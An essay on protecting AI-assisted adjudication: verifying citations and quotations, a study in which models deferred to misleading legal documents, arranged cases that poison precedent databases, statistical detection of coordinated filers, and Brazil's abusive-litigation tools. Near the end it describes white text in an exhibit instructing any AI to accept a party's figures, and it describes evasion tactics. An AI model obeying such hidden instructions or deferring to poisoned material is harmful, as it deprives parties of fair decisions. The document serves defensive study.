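Software can extract every citation from a filing and look it up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that does this by comparing citations with more than 18 million in the CourtListener database and flagging any it can't find. The institution should also compare the case name, court and year, because an invented case may carry the citation of a real one.

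A citation may be flagged only because the database is incomplete or the party mistyped it. If the lookup wrongly flags 2% of genuine citations, and errors are independent, a filing with 20 genuine citations has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The system should therefore report the individual citation and let the party correct it, without marking the whole filing as suspicious.

The software can also make the opposite error and accept an invented case as real. A judge who reprimands a lawyer for citing an invented case may name that case in the ruling, so a search for the name finds a genuine document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent these invented authorities. The software should accept a citation only if it leads to the decision itself, not to another document that mentions it.

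The institution must also obtain the text of the decision from an independent source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

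Arbitral awards are harder to check because most are confidential and no public database lists them. A party who relies on an unpublished award should give the other side a copy, and the institution should ask the body that issued the award to confirm that it is genuine. If nobody can confirm this, the system should leave the award out of the model's input.

### Is it still good law?

A real decision may no longer count as precedent because a higher court has overturned it or a legislature has changed the statute it applied. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that records how later cases treated each decision. Most good citators require a paid subscription, though Hicks says the non-profit Free Law Project is building a free one. AI drafting tools can also rely on overturned decisions. Hicks cites tests by the legal-AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes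 did so.

An adjudicating model can't be trusted to notice the problem by itself. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its scope. The models answered without documents, then with the correct documents, and then with altered versions. The researchers had changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between two provisions, so that the documents pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt told the models that they could disregard material that seemed misleading.

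| Model | Correct answers, no documents | With correct documents | With misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The misleading documents brought most of the models below the 25% they would have scored by guessing among four answers. On implicit repeal, where a new act displaces an old one without naming it, Gemini's score fell from 98.8% to 4.7%. When the researchers altered only a fifth of the passages, GPT-OSS 20B answered 35.7% of the questions correctly, which was worse than with no documents.

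People would make some of these mistakes too. If somebody changes a repeal date in the only copy a lawyer has, the lawyer will reach the wrong answer unless they remember the real date. But the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, and Gemini abandoned most of its correct answers when the documents supported different ones. The most reliable remedy is to take the text from an official source, so that the model never has to judge whether a party's version is accurate.

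Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones. Their figures only partly support these claims. Four of the seven models scored lower with misleading medical documents than with misleading legal ones. Within the GPT-OSS family, a model six times larger scored almost the same as the smaller one, and the larger of the two Qwen models did slightly better. The test covers legislation but not case law, and stronger models now exist, so the exact rates probably don't apply to a current AI adjudicator.

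### Does it say what the party claims?

Software can check a quotation by searching for the exact words in the official text. A Louisiana case in May 2026 shows why the institution needs to do this even if the party says it has checked. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven other quotations that were missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the motion, because an argument can be sound even if its citations are bad.

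An accurate quotation can still mislead. It may come from a dissent, or from a paragraph where the judge summarises an argument before rejecting it. The roofing contractor might cite a real decision that an owner "must pay on completion" and omit the next sentence, which makes an exception for serious defects. The system should show the quoted words with the surrounding passage, say which judge wrote them, and use a second model to check whether the passage supports the party's point. As Hicks says, this check still requires careful reading, so a person should do it for any authority that affects the outcome.

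Legal research tools that retrieve real cases also make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues (2025, cited by UNC Law Library) found that such tools gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time. Newer tools are probably better, but an institution should not assume that retrieval prevents these errors.

A reviewer who checks only the cited authorities will miss any that the party left out. Lawyers in most US courts must disclose binding authority that directly contradicts their case, but people without lawyers may not know that such authority exists. The institution should therefore search for contrary decisions itself and show both sides what it finds.

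### Lawful selection and collusive cases

A decision can pass all of these checks without coming from a genuine dispute, and the available decisions may still not be a fair sample of disputes. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explained how ordinary litigation can skew the record. Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, from "one-shotters", who go to court once. Unlike a one-shotter, a repeat player cares about the rule that will apply to its next hundred cases as well as the result of the current one, so it can settle the disputes likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight the ones likely to produce a favorable one.

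Suppose a company has 100 disputes and would win half of them. It settles 40 of the 50 it would lose and lets the other 60 go to a decision. The record then shows 50 wins and 10 losses, a success rate of 83%. The decisions and opponents are all genuine, so checking individual cases would find nothing wrong. If the institution also recorded the 40 settlements, a reader would at least know that the company's true success rate was between 50% and 90%.

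In a collusive case, by contrast, the two sides are not really opponents. *United States v. Johnson* (1943) began when a tenant sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent control allowed. The landlord argued that the rent-control law was unconstitutional, and the trial court agreed. It then emerged that the tenant had sued under a false name at the landlord's request. The tenant had not read the complaint and had never met his own lawyer, whom the landlord's lawyer had agreed to find. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside because there had been no real dispute.

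In *Johnson*, the US government did not claim that anyone had given the trial court false facts. A collusive case can therefore pass every test for fabricated evidence and still be worthless as precedent, because nobody seriously argued the other side. To distinguish collusion from the selection of a favourable case, a reviewer should ask who chose and paid for each side's lawyer, whether the loser had something to lose, and whether the loser made the obvious arguments. A campaign group that recruits a plaintiff to challenge a law has planned the case as carefully as the landlord did, but it is not colluding if the opponent seriously contests the case.

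Some people have gone further and sued opponents who may not have existed. In 2016 Eugene Volokh, a law professor, and Paul Levy, a lawyer, described about 25 suspicious US lawsuits over critical web pages, and Volokh later examined the practice in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021). In most of the lawsuits the plaintiff supposedly had no lawyer, yet the filings shared the same legal phrases. The supposed writers of the pages agreed at once to a court order against them. Fifteen cases gave an address for the defendant, but a private investigator found no defendant at any of those addresses.

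These plaintiffs wanted a court order, rather than a precedent, to send to Google so that it would remove the pages from its search results. The scheme relied on Google receiving many court orders and having little reason to ask how each one came about. An automated adjudicator that retrieves past decisions is in a similar position.

A party can also make the record of precedents more favorable to itself by getting a decision it lost erased. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the parties settled while their case was before the Supreme Court, and the side that had lost in the appeals court asked the Court to erase that ruling. The Court refused, holding that a settlement justifies erasing a ruling only in exceptional circumstances, partly because precedents are valuable to everyone and do not belong to the parties.

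### Six uncontested wins among twelve genuine decisions

A party might need only a few arranged cases to reverse the majority among precedents. Suppose an adjudicator's database has twelve genuine awards on whether a building owner must let the contractor repair a leak before withholding payment. Five require this, which suits contractors, and seven don't. A group of contractors then files six claims against friendly owners, who never answer. All six resulting awards require it, so the count is now eleven to seven in the contractors' favor.

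If the institution discovers that one group controlled all six, it can count them as a single case by giving each a weight of 1/6, which makes the record 6–7. In general, each decision in a set of k linked decisions gets a weight of 1/k.

| State of the record | Awards for contractors | Awards for owners |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve genuine awards | 5 | 7 |
| After six uncontested wins | 11 | 7 |
| Six linked awards counted once | 6 | 7 |
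| Only four of the six recognised as linked | 8 | 7 |
| All uncontested awards left out | 5 | 7 |
| No cases added, but three losses erased by settlement | 5 | 4 |

The correction works only if the institution finds nearly all the links, which requires comparing many cases. If it recognises m of the six as linked, the contractors' total is 12 − m, so the owners regain their majority only if it finds all six. Leaving out uncontested awards is more reliable here, because the institution already knows whether the owner answered. Neither correction helps when a party has removed losses by settling them, because nobody can weight a decision that is missing from the database.

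The number of similar awards affects what a model reads, even though the model doesn't count awards the way this table does, and one well-reasoned award may deserve more attention than ten short ones. If the search program returns the six closest matches, and the group worded its claims to resemble the disputes it expects, the arranged cases could fill all six places. The institution should therefore apply the weighting before the search results reach the model, by keeping only one award from each linked set.

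Careless weighting can also help the wrong party. Suppose 30 tenants separately sue the same landlord over deposits, argue their cases properly and win, while ten other landlords win similar cases. If the system counts the 30 wins as one because they share a landlord, the record changes from 30–10 in the tenants' favour to 10–1 against them. The system should reduce the weight of decisions when one interest controlled both sides or when nobody opposed the winner, but not just because the cases share a name or template.

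### Protecting the database of past decisions

When the institution closes a case, it should label the outcome to show whether both sides argued, the respondent failed to appear, the parties agreed on the result or the case settled. Uncontested outcomes can be common, as the defaults under the No Surprises Act show. The search program should normally return only decisions that both sides argued. If only uncontested decisions exist and it has to return one, it should show the label to both the model and the parties.

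The system should also record why it retrieved each decision, including the search query, the decision's rank and the version of the database. The parties need this record before the ruling so they can answer decisions that neither of them cited. A reviewer can also use it to rerun the case with one retrieved decision removed at a time. If removing a single decision reverses the result in several repeated runs, a person should read that decision and find out how the case behind it came about.

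People should approve each decision before it enters the database. An institution that decides 10,000 cases a year could not review them all, but it doesn't need that many examples. It could admit a few hundred, chosen partly at random, and a reviewer could check who represented each side and whether the losing side made its case. Random selection makes it harder for a party to be sure that an arranged decision will get in, though a party who files many arranged cases will probably get some through.

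Some decisions will later turn out to be forged, collusive or wrong, so the institution needs a way to remove them. It should remove a decision only for a stated reason, and keep a record of the removal. If the parties could have a decision deleted by agreement, a company could pay each winning opponent to agree and gradually erase its losses, a practice the Supreme Court rejected in *Bancorp*. The institution can protect privacy by hiding names and amounts instead of deleting the decision. After a removal, it has to decide whether to reopen cases that relied on the decision.

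An award is much harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. An institution can delete an award from a search database in seconds, but the only sure way to remove it from a model is to retrain the model without it. Awards intended for training therefore need stricter review than those intended for search. The institution should also mark awards that an AI drafted. If a model is trained on its own drafts, it can repeat an early mistake in dozens of decisions, which then all seem to support it.

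An operator can measure how exposed its system is to arranged awards by adding six invented, one-sided awards to a private copy of the database and deciding old cases again with both versions. As with framing, the operator has to compare the verdicts that change with those that change between identical runs. If arranged awards change no more verdicts than chance does, the other safeguards matter less. No operator appears to have published such a test.

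### Where the danger is inferred

Invented citations in court filings are well documented, but no public report describes anyone arranging cases to influence an automated adjudicator in real use. There are only indirect reasons to expect it. People have staged lawsuits to influence courts and search engines, and the models in these experiments readily followed the legal material they received. The parties behind the AAA's 1,500 construction awards probably did not know that a model would be trained on them, so it is unlikely that anyone staged those cases to influence it. Some of those parties may still have settled their weak cases for ordinary reasons. Parties will have more reason to arrange cases if they come to expect that new awards will be used to train later versions.

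A careful group could get past most of these safeguards by paying for a believable opponent. If that opponent files a competent answer and loses narrowly, the award looks contested and well reasoned, and a reviewer might never learn that the same group paid for both sides. This costs more than an uncontested claim, but a group with thousands of similar disputes could recover the expense. The tactic would work best on questions with few past decisions, where two or three new awards could become the majority.

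Even if nobody cheats, companies can still lawfully shape the record by choosing which cases to settle. No institution can force a company to fight cases it would rather settle, and settlements save both sides time and money. The institution can give the model the number of similar disputes that settled, but not how they would have ended otherwise. A tenant whose case resembles those 40 settled disputes may therefore face a record made up mostly of the landlord's wins.

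## Finding coordinated conduct by comparing cases

Someone who reads one file at a time will usually miss a coordinated group. Each of the six claims against friendly owners would look like an ordinary case in which the respondent failed to answer. Comparing them might show that they share a bank account, a phone or several pages of text. Reviewers find most volume abuse and most arranged cases only through such links. However, honest people also share lawyers, addresses and grievances, so the same comparisons can wrongly implicate them.

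### Signs that appear only across files

| What repeats | What it may mean | Common honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical text | One writer invents claims for many names | A legal-aid form, or one lawyer with many clients |
| An address, bank account or device | One person controls several claimants | A family, a homeless shelter or a library computer |
| A photograph | One damaged object supports several claims | One leak damaged the ceiling of a shared flat |
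| A burst of filings | A filer wants to overwhelm the respondent | A cancelled flight, or a legal deadline |
| An unusually high win rate | The filer has found a weakness in the system, or controls the opponents | The filer takes only strong cases |
| Withdrawals after unfavourable drafts | The filer hides losses and tries again | The filer learned that the claim was weak |

Photographs need a different kind of hash from the one that protects stored files, because cropping or resaving a picture changes an ordinary hash completely. A perceptual hash is a code computed from the picture's broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same code. Photographs of two different cracked phones on a white table might also get nearly the same code, so a person should look at every match.

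Withdrawals can inflate a filer's win rate, just as selective settlement does. A filer who would win 55 of 100 claims, but withdraws 25 of the other 45 after unfavourable provisional decisions, wins 73% of the remaining 75. An operator should therefore record each withdrawal with the provisional decision that preceded it. A filer who drops most losing claims isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, but it is more suspicious if the same claims come back under other names.

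### Overlapping word sequences

To find near-copies, software splits each filing into overlapping sequences of words and counts how many of them two filings share:

overlap = sequences found in both filings / sequences found in either filing.

Suppose one buyer writes "The parcel never arrived and the seller refused to refund me", and another writes the same sentence with "shop" instead of "seller". Each sentence has eleven words, which make nine three-word sequences. The changed word appears in three of them, so the sentences share six. Together they contain 9 + 9 − 6 = 12 different sequences, so the overlap is 6/12, or 50%.

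A single changed word reduces the overlap between two long documents much less than between two short ones. If two 1,000-word statements differ only in ten scattered names and dates, they share 946 of the 1,046 five-word sequences found in either, or about 90%. People who describe similar events in their own words usually share very few of these sequences.

Comparing every pair takes too long in a large archive, since a million filings make about 500 billion pairs. Software can instead use a formula to turn each sequence into a number that looks random, and keep only the lowest number for each filing. The chance that two filings have the same lowest number equals their overlap. With 100 different formulas, two filings that overlap by 90% will match on about 90 numbers. The software can then use an index to find filings that share several numbers, and fully compare only those.

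Software can also compare meaning, as it does when searching for past decisions. This finds reworded copies, but it also matches honest customers who complain about the same fee. Long shared sequences of words are better evidence of a common author.

### From shared identifiers to clusters

Software links any two filings that share an identifier, such as an address, account or device. To build a cluster, it starts with one filing, adds every filing linked to it, then adds every filing linked to those, and continues until it finds no more. If claim A shares a phone number with claim B, and B shares a bank account with claim C, all three belong to one cluster even though A and C share no identifier.

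Linking claimants who share identifiers, such as phone numbers, into a network finds groups that rotate their phones and accounts, but one false link can join two unrelated groups. Among 10,000 claimants there are about 50 million pairs. If two unrelated claimants have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing an identifier, perhaps through a typing error or a recycled phone number, the network will contain about 50 false links.

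Rare identifiers are more useful than common ones for linking filings. A bank account shared by three claimants is worth asking about, but a shared address in a building with 400 flats is almost no evidence of coordination. The operator can ignore very common identifiers and require two different kinds of link before grouping filings. A lawyer's office address should connect clients to the lawyer but not to one another, because otherwise a firm's unrelated clients would appear to be coordinating.

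The operator should also search for links between the two sides of a case. If a contractor and the owner she is suing upload their files from the same device, someone should check whether one person controls both parties. Finding these links also lets the institution count a group of arranged awards as a single decision when it weighs past decisions.

### Comparing a filer's wins with a baseline

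To tell whether a filer's win rate is unusually high, the operator needs to know how many wins to expect. For each of the filer's cases, the operator takes the rate at which other filers win similar cases, then adds these rates up. If a filer brought 50 claims over unpaid invoices, which others win 60% of the time, and 50 over defective work, which others win 50% of the time, the expected number of wins is 30 + 25 = 55. Similar cases should match on anything that legitimately affects the result, such as the amount claimed and whether the respondent answered.

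Suppose this filer wins 70. Treating each case as an independent 55% chance, the probability that an honest filer would do at least this well is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 70 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k wins from 100 cases. The sum is about 0.0015, or 1.5 in 1,000.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the operator found this filer by testing everyone. If it tests 2,000 filers with 100 cases each, about three honest ones will do this well by luck, because 2,000 × 0.0015 = 3. The 1.5 in 1,000 is the chance that an honest filer gets such a result, not the chance that a filer with such a result is honest.

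### Correcting for 2,000 comparisons

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of flagging even one honest filer at or below 5%, the operator would flag only results with a probability below 0.05/2,000, or 1 in 40,000. A filer would need at least 76 wins to be flagged. A manipulator whose true win rate is 70% would reach 76 only about 11% of the time, so the correction would miss most such manipulators.

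The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of flagged filers who are honest. The operator lists the filers from the least to the most probable result. With 2,000 filers and a limit of 20%, the operator finds the last filer on the list whose probability is at most rank × 0.20/2,000, and flags that filer and everyone above. If our filer ranks 20th, the cutoff is 0.002 and the operator flags it. If it ranks fifth, the cutoff is 0.0005, and its probability is too high. Rank matters because luck alone should produce about three results this good, and three out of 20 is a much smaller share than three out of five.

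The operator can also wait for new cases. An honest filer with a true win rate of 55% has about a 4% chance of winning 64 or more of the next 100, while a filer with a true win rate of 70% has a 92% chance.

All these calculations assume that honest filers have the same true win rate once the operator has adjusted for case type, but some lawyers are better than others or choose their cases more carefully. The table assumes that 20 of the 2,000 filers are manipulators with a true win rate of 70%. In its last column, honest filers' true win rates vary around 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds are between 50% and 60%.

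| Rule for flagging | Manipulators flagged | Honest filers flagged, all at 55% | Honest filers flagged, rates vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 wins in 100 | 11 | 3 | about 40 |
| 76 wins in 100 | 2 | almost none | 3 or 4 |
| 70 wins in 100, then 64 in the next 100 | 10 | almost none | about 20 |

With this modest variation, the first rule flags almost four honest filers for every manipulator. A retest clears honest filers who were merely lucky, but it still flags those who win more often because they are skilled. The operator should therefore estimate how much win rates vary among ordinary filers and use that wider range as the baseline.

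Cases may also depend on one another. If a company overcharged 100 customers in the same way, the customers will probably all win or all lose, so 100 wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to 100. The test is least reliable for groups that share a real grievance, who are also the people most at risk of being wrongly accused.

A flag is therefore a reason to read the files, but it doesn't prove that the filer cheated. Even results far better than chance would explain could come from a good lawyer, and the statistics can't show whether skill or cheating produced them.

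### What bid-rigging screens have achieved

Competition authorities have used similar statistics to look for bid-rigging, in which firms that should compete for a contract secretly agree who will win and the others submit bids meant to lose. Because the firms don't calculate these losing bids independently, the bids may be unusually close together, or there may be an unusual gap between them and the winning bid.

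In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues studied a cartel that sold frozen fish to the US military. When the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Huber and Imhof's *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019) used the pattern of bids to classify Swiss construction tenders as rigged or competitive. The programs correctly classified more than 80% of the tenders left out of their training data.

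That is a good result but, as with other checks, where rigging is uncommon many of the alarms would be false. If 100 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and a screen correctly classifies 80% of the rigged tenders and 80% of the others, only 31% of its alarms are correct.

Researchers could measure how well these screens worked because investigators had already established which tenders were rigged. Arbitration has no comparable public collection of cases proven to have been arranged, so an operator can't assume a screen would work as well there.

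### Brazil's Recommendation 159 and its monitoring tools

Brazil has made the largest public effort to find abuse by comparing cases. In October 2024 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, issued guidance on abusive litigation. In CNJ's *Recomendação nº 159 de 23 de outubro de 2024* (2024), the council advises judges to watch for conduct that seems lawful in one case but may show an improper purpose across many cases or over time. It lists 20 signs, including:

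- petitions that are identical except for the claimant's personal details
- one dispute split into several lawsuits
- many cases in the hands of a few lawyers, sometimes based far from the court
- claimants who drop a case after a judge refuses an interim order or asks for proof.

The guidance also covers abuse by defendants. It recommends that courts share data to catch filers who move between regions, subject to data-protection law.

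*Redução da litigiosidade*, by Madeira, a member of the council, describes a planned national system with three stages. The first would monitor basic data on every new lawsuit in Brazil and group suits that form unusual concentrations, such as a sudden rise in suits against one defendant. The second would map the links between the parties, lawyers and firms in each group and give the group a risk score. The third would compare the text of petitions in the highest-scoring groups and hash documents such as powers of attorney to find the same file in different people's cases.

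This order saves computing time because the system runs the slow comparison on only a few groups. But if a filer spreads claims thinly enough that the first stage doesn't flag them, the third stage never examines them. Judges would receive a report on each high-risk group and could label its cases in bulk, but this risks mislabeling genuine claims in the group.

On 30 June 2026 the council launched Atalaia, an AI platform that compares cases across courts. It cross-checks parties, lawyers and documents using Codex, the national repository, according to *CNJ lança plataforma de inteligência artificial para identificação de litigância abusiva* (Ferreira, 2026), a summary written for an industry federation. The council expects Atalaia to separate abuse from legitimate mass claims, but the summary gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Edson Fachin, who heads both the council and the Supreme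 Court, presented the platform as an aid that would not replace judges, according to *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (Brasil 247, 2026). Because Codex stores plain text, finding a reused photograph or scanned signature would require the original files.

Some courts already had their own tools. The Goiás state court built Berna, which reads legal documents and groups similar ones, according to O Popular. CNJ's *Diagnóstico sobre o enfrentamento da litigância abusiva no Poder Judiciário* (2025), which the council commissioned from the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, found that most courts relied on dashboards that show sudden increases in filings. Somebody has to check these dashboards, and usually does so only after a complaint. One court's software sent automatic alerts about lawyers who filed many similar cases, but few people used it. Another court flagged airline booking codes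 that appeared in more than one lawsuit. A shared code is a much better sign of a split claim than similar wording, because unrelated passengers seldom have the same one.

### What the Brazilian figures establish

The researchers analysed 10,843 cases in which the files mentioned abusive litigation and 18,928 randomly chosen civil and labour cases. They also interviewed 53 people, 43% of whom worked in the judiciary. They estimated that significant signs of abuse, though not proof of it, appeared in 3% of civil cases in the least affected state courts and 15% in the most affected.

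Other estimates are much higher. Jovem Pan's *Litigância abusiva*, a column by a lawyer for companies, puts the share at nearly three in ten civil cases in state courts. One state judge told the researchers that over 90% of the cases before them were abusive, while other interviewees considered abuse very rare. When definitions differ this much, a detector's accuracy depends on whose judgment its developers treat as correct.

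The cost estimates have a similar problem. The council cites the Minas Gerais state court's estimate of R$10.7 billion for 2020. According to Estado de Minas' *Litigância predatória na mira do CNJ* (2024), the court multiplied the number of lawsuits it considered not to be based on real disputes, about 1.3 million, by the average cost of a case, about R$8,270. The total is too high if generic lawsuits that judges dismiss early cost less than average, and it also depends on the 1.3 million being right.

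The study's clearest finding is that cases involving alleged abuse were concentrated among a few lawyers, but not among a few claimants. In some courts, these lawyers handled between 5% and 20% of all civil cases. They settled much less often than other lawyers and lost more often. However, most of their cases showed no abuse, so a court that treated a lawyer's name as proof of abuse would mostly punish genuine claimants.

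Veja's *A conta oculta da litigância predatória* describes an extreme example from Mato Grosso do Sul, where one lawyer had brought 43.6% of the state's lawsuits over allegedly fraudulent payroll loans and 80% of that lawyer's suits failed. The failure rate has to be compared with that of other lawyers in such cases, because 80% would call for an explanation if they lose 30% but would be unremarkable if they lose 75%. In a case from the same state, the Superior Court of Justice held that judges who see signs of abuse may ask claimants to show that the lawsuit is authentic and that they have a real interest in it.

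In January 2026, the São Paulo state court's oversight office noticed that one lawyer had filed about 800 of the 900 cases in a small district. This led to a criminal investigation, and prosecutors launched an operation in October. Jovem Pan's column *Litigância abusiva* stresses that the investigation is still open and that the number of lawsuits does not by itself show a crime.

Judges seem to agree that volume alone is not enough to show abuse. The researchers found that decisions confirming abuse usually relied on four or more criteria. Evidence of fraud or bad faith and the splitting of claims made the most difference. Yet only about 15% of the state-court decisions that recognised abuse explicitly identified bad faith.

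### Poor claimants with a common grievance

Many Brazilian lawyers object to the whole approach. Moro (2026), in *O antissindicalismo mudou de endereço e tem o CEP da advocacia*, argues that the accusation of "predatory litigation" was once aimed at trade unions and is now aimed at labour lawyers. Magalhães and Silva (2024), in *Revista Eletrônica do Tribunal Regional do Trabalho do Paraná*, call the term pejorative and prefer "abusive", though they accept that judges need some power to deal with the problem. Estadão's *Litigância predatória* reports that leaders of the bar fear the debate will criminalise legal practice, and dismisses the fear as misinformed or electorally motivated. That reply addresses the leaders' motives more than their worry, since a bad filter can harm lawyers' clients even if nobody intends to criminalise lawyers.

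The CNJ study contains evidence for this worry. In the Minas Gerais state court, cases against mining companies made up 30% of the sample of cases that discussed abuse, but under 5% of all cases. Many concerned the 2019 collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho. Such a disaster produces thousands of similar claims against one company, often through the same few lawyers, so honest victims match several of the signs on the council's list. Some of those claims may have been fraudulent, but their similarity cannot show which ones. Interviewees said the alerts some courts had started to use could not yet separate abuse from ordinary mass litigation.

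Most cases in which abuse came up ended without a decision on the merits. Typically, the judge asked for more documents and nobody supplied them. A lawyer who invented the claim would have none to supply, but a poor client might also fail to get a recent proof of address in time. A high dismissal rate is therefore not proof that the filter picked the right cases. Interviewees also said the extra demands fall hardest on vulnerable people.

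Freezing a whole group of cases has the same weakness. A court in Caxias, in the state of Maranhão, suspended hundreds of loan cases after finding forged documents and improper recruitment of clients. *Inovações no combate à litigância predatória* (Silva, 2025) presents this as a success, but any client in that group whose bank really had cheated them would also have to wait.

Some interviewees, including people from a consumer association, regarded large defendants as the abusers because these defendants ignore settled precedent and make each customer sue. One labour-court interviewee described companies that dismiss groups of workers without paying them, in order to pay later in instalments through the court. An operator can use the same statistics to test for such conduct by defendants. If a company loses 900 of 1,000 disputes over one fee and still refuses every refund, that pattern is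 at least as informative as the similarity of the customers' complaints.

Hearings were one of the few remedies that both judges and lawyers supported. In a short call, a claimant can explain what happened and confirm that they know about the case. An automated adjudicator can offer these calls to a random sample of a flagged group without requiring new documents from everyone.

### Templates and chatbots

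Legal-aid offices give the same form to thousands of people, which creates false matches. Suppose two tenants who have never met use the same 800-word form and each adds 200 words of their own. About 67% of the distinct five-word sequences across their two statements appear in both. If the software first removes every sequence that appears in the form, the overlap falls to almost nothing. Two invented claims with the same 200-word personal story would still match. To remove the form's text, the institution needs copies of the common forms, which legal-aid offices and bar associations could provide.

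A chatbot's influence on wording is harder to subtract because it doesn't produce fixed text. It may describe many people's leaking roofs in similar phrases and the same order. Many honest claimants already seem to use one, judging by Cohen-Sasson's estimate for US complaints. To measure this effect, the operator can ask volunteers to describe different invented disputes with the help of popular chatbots, and compare the results. Statements that really match should overlap clearly more than these unrelated ones do. The operator has to repeat the test whenever the popular models change.

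Dishonest filers can also use chatbots to avoid detection, because a chatbot can write 500 versions of one false story that share hardly any word sequences. Low textual similarity should therefore never count as evidence that filings are independent. Shared facts, such as the same serial number or the same unlikely events in the same order on the same dates, are more useful for detecting coordination.

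### Filers who adapt

Filers change their behaviour once they know what an institution looks for. Interviewees in the CNJ study said that lawyers in Brazil move to another district or state when a court begins to act against them. At the time of the study, no system would have detected a lawyer filing the same ten lawsuits at opposite ends of the country with only the proof of address changed. Atalaia is meant to detect such filings, but a filer can respond by changing more than the address.

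Splitting cases among names also defeats the outcome test. If the filer who won 70 of 100 cases divides them equally among ten names, each name wins seven of ten on average. An honest filer with a 55% win rate wins at least seven of ten 27% of the time, so none of the names stands out. The operator should therefore build clusters before testing each cluster's combined record. It has to choose the clusters without looking at the results, because anyone who searches through enough combinations will find some group with an impressive record.

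The operator can publish the kinds of comparison it makes, so parties can challenge them, but keep the exact thresholds private. It should also check a random sample of unflagged cases. Otherwise it will learn only about the methods it already catches, and a fall in alarms could mean either less manipulation or better evasion.

### Privacy and confidential awards

To look for links between cases, an institution has to keep bank details, addresses and perhaps device records for many people who have done nothing wrong. A cluster can also reveal that two people live together, or that a claimant once used a shelter's computer. The institution should keep only the identifiers it needs, delete them after a fixed period, and show reviewers a link only when they are working on a case that involves it.

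Institutions can compare records without exchanging the raw details. Each one uses the same secret key to convert its phone and bank account numbers into codes, and they look for codes that match. This protects the numbers from outsiders, but anyone who holds the key can test every possible number until one matches. A separate body should therefore hold the key and run the comparison.

Cases are also harder to compare in arbitration because the records are mostly confidential. A provider can usually search its own files to administer its cases, but it may have no right to share what it finds. If a group brings ten arranged cases before each of five providers, each provider sees only ten of the fifty. Providers could add a rule that parties consent to a limited comparison across providers, using only coded identifiers and basic outcomes. California already requires arbitration companies to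 publish some data on consumer cases, including the business's name and who won. Outsiders can use this data to check a business's win rate but not to find shared bank accounts.

Small, patient and well-funded groups are the most likely to escape detection. They can pay real people to lend their names, give each one a separate phone and account, and have a chatbot word every statement differently. These measures cost money, so comparing cases makes large frauds made up of small claims less profitable. It does much less to stop someone who needs only three favourable awards on a new question, because three cases are too few for any statistical test and might share nothing that the institution records.

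## Acting on a suspected manipulation

When manipulation is rare, most flags concern honest parties. The institution therefore has to protect the decision as soon as a flag is raised, but wait to assign blame until a person has examined the evidence.

### From the flag to a corrected decision

Suppose screening finds white text in one of the roofing contractor's exhibits instructing any AI model to accept the contractor's figures. The institution first locks the stored original, the clean copy, the model's version and instructions, and every draft, because it may have to rerun the case later. In Brazil, the presidency of the Superior Court of Justice has ordered such attempts to be certified in the case file, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), an article that also promotes a detection tool. A record that describes the text without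 speculation about who put it there helps a later court.

While a file is flagged, the system should pause the automated decision, issue no draft or refund, and let no deadline that depends on the file expire. However, a party who benefits from delay, such as an owner who owes $60,000, might raise one suspicion after another to prolong the pause. Limiting the first examination to a few days reduces that incentive, and work can continue on issues that the flagged file doesn't affect.

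Both sides should receive the same notice, stating what the check found and its false-alarm rate, since the owner's software may also have processed the sentence. If the flag came from comparing cases, the notice may have to omit a stranger's address or bank details. In that case, the reviewer should not count anything against the contractor that she had no chance to answer.

The contractor explains where the document came from and supplies the version she received. Estado de Minas notes that downloaded templates and other people's drafts can carry hidden commands into a lawyer's own filing. If the supplier confirms that its brochure has contained the line for years, the accusation is dropped, but the model still has to be given a copy without the line.

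A human reviewer then decides separately who was responsible for the text and who should win the dispute. A party who cheated may still be owed money. In the Parauapebas case, for example, the worker won part of his claim despite his lawyers' hidden instruction. The reviewer can disregard a forged invoice and decide the rest on the remaining evidence. After correcting the outcome, the institution searches closed cases for the same sentence, file or uploader.

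### Keeping the attacked model out of the inquiry

The model that read the hidden instruction should not judge the incident, because whatever distorted its summary can also distort its account of what happened. Even if the model did not follow the instruction, the file does not show who wrote it or what the contractor knew.

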